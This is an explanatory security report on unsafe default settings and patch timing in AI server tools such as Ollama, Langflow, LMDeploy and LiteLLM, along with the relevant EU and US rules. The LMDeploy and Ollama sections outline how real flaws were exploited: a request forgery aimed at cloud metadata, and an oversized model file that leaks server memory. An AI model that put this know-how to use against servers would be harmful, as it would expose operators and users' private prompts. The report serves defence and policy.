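Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) studied 25 popular administrative tools in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*. On June 3, 2021, they scanned the whole IPv4 internet for servers where these tools let strangers run code or take control without logging in, and found 4,221.

| Product | Safe by default in 2021? | Exposed servers | Open to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's API | No | 893 | 73.6% |
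| Hadoop | No | 923 | 60.2% |
| Nomad | No | 1,231 | 59.2% |
| Zeppelin notebooks | No | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Since December 2016 | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Consul | Yes | 9,447 | 2.0% |
| Kubernetes | Yes | 706,235 | 0.1% |

Every product with about 5% or more of its servers open had an unsafe default, except for website software that is open only until its owner finishes installing it. A popular product with safe defaults can still have many open servers. Kubernetes had 495, nearly as many as Hadoop, because so many more people use it.

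Jupyter Notebook is especially informative because its default settings changed. Since version 4.3, it has generated a random token or password that users need to log in. Very old versions accounted for less than 5% of the notebook servers in the scan but 80% of the vulnerable ones. More than half of the very old servers were therefore vulnerable, compared with about 0.7% of the rest.

The true effect of the login is probably smaller than that, because people who haven't updated a notebook in five years may be careless about other settings too. Karl and colleagues also report that most of the insecure notebooks ran releases that already required a password, from slightly after the change. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% figure unless "very old" includes those releases. If it does, many of the open servers belonged to people who had turned the login off. An update had locked many users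 out of notebooks they had used for years, and an answer on the programming site Stack Overflow, with over 80,000 views, showed how to remove the password, with a warning that this was "very unsafe".

Hadoop, a system for processing data on many machines, is a rough comparison because it kept its unsafe default. Its open servers were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases, so people were still putting new insecure ones online. Jupyter's open servers mostly ran older versions. Jupyter's new default therefore probably did prevent exposure, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

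A new default does little for existing servers, at least for the first few years, because old installations stay in use. Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 servers every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still open at the end. Owners who acted mostly removed the exposure instead of repairing the software. They had taken 43.2% of the servers offline or put them behind a firewall. Just 3.2% were still online and no longer vulnerable, and some of those may have been websites where an attacker had completed the installation. Only 2.4% of the servers received any update.

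### Safe defaults for AI tools

The precedent supports safe defaults for AI tools fairly well, and it fits the contrast between Ollama, which has no login, and Open WebUI, which has one. *InferD* (2026), which describes a honeypot system for AI servers, argues that exposure is due to the instructions for products such as Ollama and Ray, not just to carelessness.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the code of MCP servers with an automated scanner and corrected the results for false alarms. It estimates that 6.8% would be exposed without authentication, mostly because of three recurring settings: listening on every address, accepting requests from any website, and switching authentication off. Current templates and frameworks made these settings the easiest to use, which suggests that a few framework developers could fix much of the problem by changing what they supply. The estimate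 is based on published code rather than running servers, so it doesn't measure how many MCP servers strangers can actually use.

Maintainers keep setup easy because every extra step drives away some new users and brings support requests from the others. The developers of GoCD, a tool for building and releasing software, say in their documentation that starting without a login is "great for a trial", but they tell users to change it soon afterwards. Many tools also began as programs for one person on one machine, where a login protects very little. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) describes Jupyter as one of these, and notes that encryption and rules about which websites may connect are difficult to configure outside a standard setup.

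Langflow's change in October 2026 creates work for existing users. Version 1.13 requires a login, which Langflow lists as a breaking change. Administrators have to prepare an account with a password before upgrading, and there are recovery instructions for those who didn't. Development branches still log users in automatically, so teams that build from them don't get the new default.

IBM has also registered Langflow's old default as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103. The CVE programme had rejected a similar entry for Ray's optional login because Ray's makers didn't consider it a flaw. A company's vulnerability scan can therefore miss an unsafe default if the software's maker sees nothing wrong with it. Under Langflow's old default, visitors received an administrator's token that was valid for 365 days. Operators should also check whether old tokens still work after the upgrade, because changing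 the default doesn't necessarily cancel them.

A good compromise is to require a login only when the operator opens the service to other machines. Redis has done something similar since version 3.2, released in 2016. It refuses connections from other machines if it has no password and the operator hasn't chosen an address. This doesn't affect someone trying out the software on a laptop, but an operator has to deliberately change the settings before opening it to a network. Ollama could do the same, except in its container, which has to listen on every address.

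Warnings are a much less certain remedy. Karl and colleagues found eight Polynote notebooks, all of them open, despite a prominent warning on the download page. This doesn't prove that warnings fail, because people who heeded the warning wouldn't have appeared in the scan.

### Hours from advisory to attack

AI platforms behind a login or on a private network still need updates, but these protections affect how urgent the updates are. Sysdig measured how soon attackers hit its decoy servers after each of three flaws in AI products was published.

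Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes a request forgery flaw in LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The flaw was in how LMDeploy fetched images from addresses that users supplied. The first attempt to exploit it came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main advisory database. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to reach the cloud metadata service, looked for databases on the same machine, and tested a management function that can disconnect the machines serving a model. LMDeploy has far fewer users than vLLM or Ollama, so a small user base doesn't seem to give much protection.

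Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 on March 18, 2026 at 16:04, 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory came out on March 17 at 20:05. For CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's key check, Sysdig measured a gap of 36 hours and 7 minutes. The LiteLLM attacker directly targeted the tables that hold keys and settings, but Sysdig saw no sign that they used any stolen key.

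Two of these times depend on which publication date is used. LMDeploy and LiteLLM each published an advisory on their own project page several days before it reached the main database. The first attempts came about 84 hours after the project's own advisory for LMDeploy and 127 hours after it for LiteLLM. Sysdig counts from the later date because most automated alerts do too. That is reasonable for a company that relies on those alerts, but an attacker who follows the project can see the advisory earlier.

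The times also come from one company's decoys, some of which went online only after the advisory. Attackers may have tried a real server earlier, and many other servers will have received their first attempt much later. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks on running systems and recommends it on the grounds that patching is too slow, so it has an interest in short times. The timestamps are still precise enough to be useful.

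No public exploit code existed for the LMDeploy or Langflow flaws when the attacks began. Attackers apparently worked from the advisories, which named the vulnerable functions. Sysdig suspects that attackers use language models to turn such advisories into exploits. This is plausible given how well current models write code, but traffic to a decoy can't show whether a model wrote the exploit.

### What weekly updates leave open

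If a company updates its AI software at the same time every week and an advisory with a fix can appear at any moment, the wait for the next update is between 0 and 168 hours, with every length equally likely. If the first attack comes *T* hours after the advisory, the chance that the update comes first is *T*/168. The average time the server remains vulnerable after the first attack is (168 − *T*)²/336 hours, counting cases where the update comes first as zero.

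| Flaw and starting point | First attempt | Chance that the weekly update comes first | Average time open after the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, main database | 12.5 hours | 7% | 3.0 days |
| LMDeploy, project page | 84 hours | 50% | 21 hours |
| Langflow | 20 hours | 12% | 2.7 days, if a fix had existed |
| LiteLLM, main database | 36 hours | 21% | 2.2 days |
| LiteLLM, project page | 127 hours | 76% | 5 hours |

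Weekly patching is therefore too slow for an exposed server, and many organisations take longer. Sysdig cites a median of about 20 days to install a patch. Daily updates would have installed the fix before the LiteLLM attack and had about an even chance of preceding the LMDeploy one. The rows for the project pages look better because they assume that a company installs every new release each week without waiting for an alert, and that the fix was already available when the project published its advisory.

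Fast updates also conflict with the defence against malicious packages. A three-day cooldown on new releases would have avoided the compromised LiteLLM versions, but it is longer than all three times measured from the main database. Operators can exempt security fixes from the cooldown, but someone must first identify them as security fixes.

Installing every official Langflow update promptly would still have left it vulnerable. On March 26, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that they had run the public exploit successfully against the newest official release, 1.8.2. The release notes and the US vulnerability database both described that version as fixed. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended an unfinished nightly build until version 1.9.0 was ready.

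CISA had added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue the day before, a week after Sysdig saw the first attempts, and gave federal agencies until April 8 to address it, according to GCVE. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on April 13, five days after that deadline and 27 days after the advisory. The announcement covers a new AI assistant and other features but doesn't mention the flaw. Agencies couldn't have met the deadline with an official release, but CISA's entry also allowed them to apply other mitigations or stop using the product.

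Blocking access from the internet would have worked on the first day. A firewall rule takes minutes to add, doesn't depend on the maker and also covers unpublished flaws. The company still needs the update, because an employee, someone with a stolen VPN login or an intruder on a neighbouring server can still reach the flaw. But with far fewer potential attackers, it can reasonably take a few days to test the update. If a service has to stay public, the company needs somebody who can take it offline at night.

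### A fix that nobody announced

Ollama's CVE-2026-7482 illustrates another weakness of updates that depend on security alerts. An Ollama server can convert a model file to a smaller format. The file lists the size of each block of weights, and older versions didn't check whether the file contained that much data. According to Borecraft, a file that overstated the size made the server read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory. Ollama wrote the contents of that memory into the new model, which the attacker could then tell it to upload to an outside address.

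That memory can contain other people's prompts and data that connected tools send through Ollama, as Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* points out. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, rates its severity at 9.1 out of 10 in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). A reverse proxy that allowed only text generation would have blocked the attack, and a limit on outbound connections would have stopped the upload.

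Indusface gives the fullest timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2 | Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, reports the flaw to Ollama |
| February 25 | Ollama shares a fix, and asks Attias to request the CVE number |
| February 26 | Attias warns that an unmarked fix leaves operators exposed |
| March 2 and 26 | Attias asks MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, for a number and gets no reply |
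| April 28 | Another organisation, Echo, assigns the number |
| May 1 | Echo publishes the record |

Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, released on February 25. For the next 65 days, a scanner that compared installed software with the CVE list would not have flagged older versions for it, though anyone who read the changes to Ollama's public code could have worked out the flaw. The LMDeploy and Langflow advisories contained details that helped attackers, but keeping quiet about Ollama's fix mainly hid it from the people who needed to install it.

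A company that updated Ollama every month would have been safe before the flaw was assigned an identifier. By May, the current version was 0.23.2. Updating only in response to alerts would have left the company vulnerable until the alert, and it would then have had to find every copy of Ollama in a hurry. This is a good reason to record each service's version in the inventory and compare it with both the newest release and the list of known flaws. A server many releases behind deserves attention even if the scanner finds nothing.

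Scanners also often fail to detect missing logins. Karl and colleagues tested two leading commercial scanners on their 18 insecure installations. One identified five of the problems, and the other identified three.

### What the law requires of makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest attempt to make safe defaults a legal duty. It entered into force in December 2024, and its main requirements, as adopted, apply from December 11, 2027. Makers who place software on the EU market will have to supply it in a secure default configuration, protect it from unauthorised access and limit its attack surface, including its external interfaces. The rule on defaults exempts only tailor-made products whose business customers agree to a different configuration. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

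Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they will also have to publish information about a flaw once they have released the fix, unless a delay is justified. This publication rule addresses almost exactly what went wrong with CVE-2026-7482.

It is less clear how much of this covers AI tools, because many of them are open source. The Act doesn't apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, such as a volunteer's MCP server. Foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use count as "stewards", with lighter duties and no fines. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it isn't bound by the rule on secure defaults. A company that builds a commercial product from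 open-source parts is responsible for the whole product.

Many AI tools fall between these groups. Ollama is free to download, but its maker sells a cloud service that the program can connect to. The Act can treat software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform for selling other services, so Ollama might have to comply, though regulators and courts may take years to settle such cases. A foundation owns Ray's code while Anyscale sells a hosted version, so the legal duties for Ray may be divided between them.

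The Act also doesn't define a secure default in detail. It mentions authentication as one way to control access, but a program that has no login and accepts only local connections could arguably comply. The Act regulates products rather than the people who run them, so if the purchasing company downloads Ollama for its own use and opens it to the internet, the Act doesn't require the company to close the port. Other EU rules on network security may require this if they cover the company's sector.

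### Deadlines and advice for operators

CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws apply to operators, but only to US federal civilian agencies. A binding directive from November 2021, BOD 22-01, normally gives agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws. CISA can shorten this, and gave them three days for the Ray flaw it listed in August 2026. It encourages companies to fix the flaws on its list too, but can't compel them.

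A flaw needs a CVE number, evidence of attacks and a clear remedy before CISA will list it. CVE-2026-7482 therefore couldn't have been listed before late April, and a server that has no login would not normally be listed at all. In June 2023 CISA also gave agencies 14 days to take exposed management interfaces off the internet or put strong access controls in front of them. That order covers equipment such as routers, firewalls and load balancers, so it leaves out most of the AI tools described here.

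The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that run AI systems made by somebody else. Most of its recommendations would be familiar to a payments team, including a second factor for administrators, a login on every exposed API and firewalls that allow only listed connections. It also recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines.

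The US standards institute NIST proposed a set of control overlays for AI in August 2025. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. The proposal covers five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. US law requires federal agencies to apply controls from the catalogue, while companies can choose to apply them or accept them in a contract. The catalogue leaves many values for each organisation to fill in, such as how many days it has to install security updates. An AI overlay with a suggested deadline for exposed servers would be more useful than another recommendation to patch promptly.

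| | Cyber Resilience Act | CISA's exploited-flaw deadlines | 2024 NSA and partner guidance | NIST catalogue and AI overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Makers of commercial products in the EU | US federal civilian agencies | Nobody | Federal agencies, for the catalogue |
| Login | Suitable access control, which may include a login | Nothing general | Login on exposed APIs, second factor for administrators | A separate identity for each user |
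| Segmentation | Nothing for the operator's network | Nothing general | Protected boundaries around the AI system | Controlled boundaries between systems |
| Exposure | Secure default settings and few external interfaces | Only as a mitigation for a listed flaw | Firewalls that allow only listed connections | Block by default, allow by exception |
| Time to repair | Without delay, by the maker | Usually two weeks, sometimes three days | Regular updates | A period the organisation sets |

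CISA's usual deadline is two weeks, but attackers tried the three flaws that Sysdig timed within half a day to a day and a half. Even CISA's three-day deadline is longer than that, and it starts only when CISA lists the flaw. Going by Langflow's dates, an agency that meets every deadline can still leave an exposed server open to attack for most of a month.

None of the four tracks how many AI services strangers can use without a login, or whether that number falls after a rule takes effect. A maker can comply with the Act while thousands of old copies of its product stay online, and an agency can report that it has repaired every listed flaw without counting servers that never had a login. Langflow and Ray both changed their defaults in 2026, so researchers could measure the effect by repeating the same scan every few months, recording each server's version, and testing whether it lets in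 a caller without credentials.
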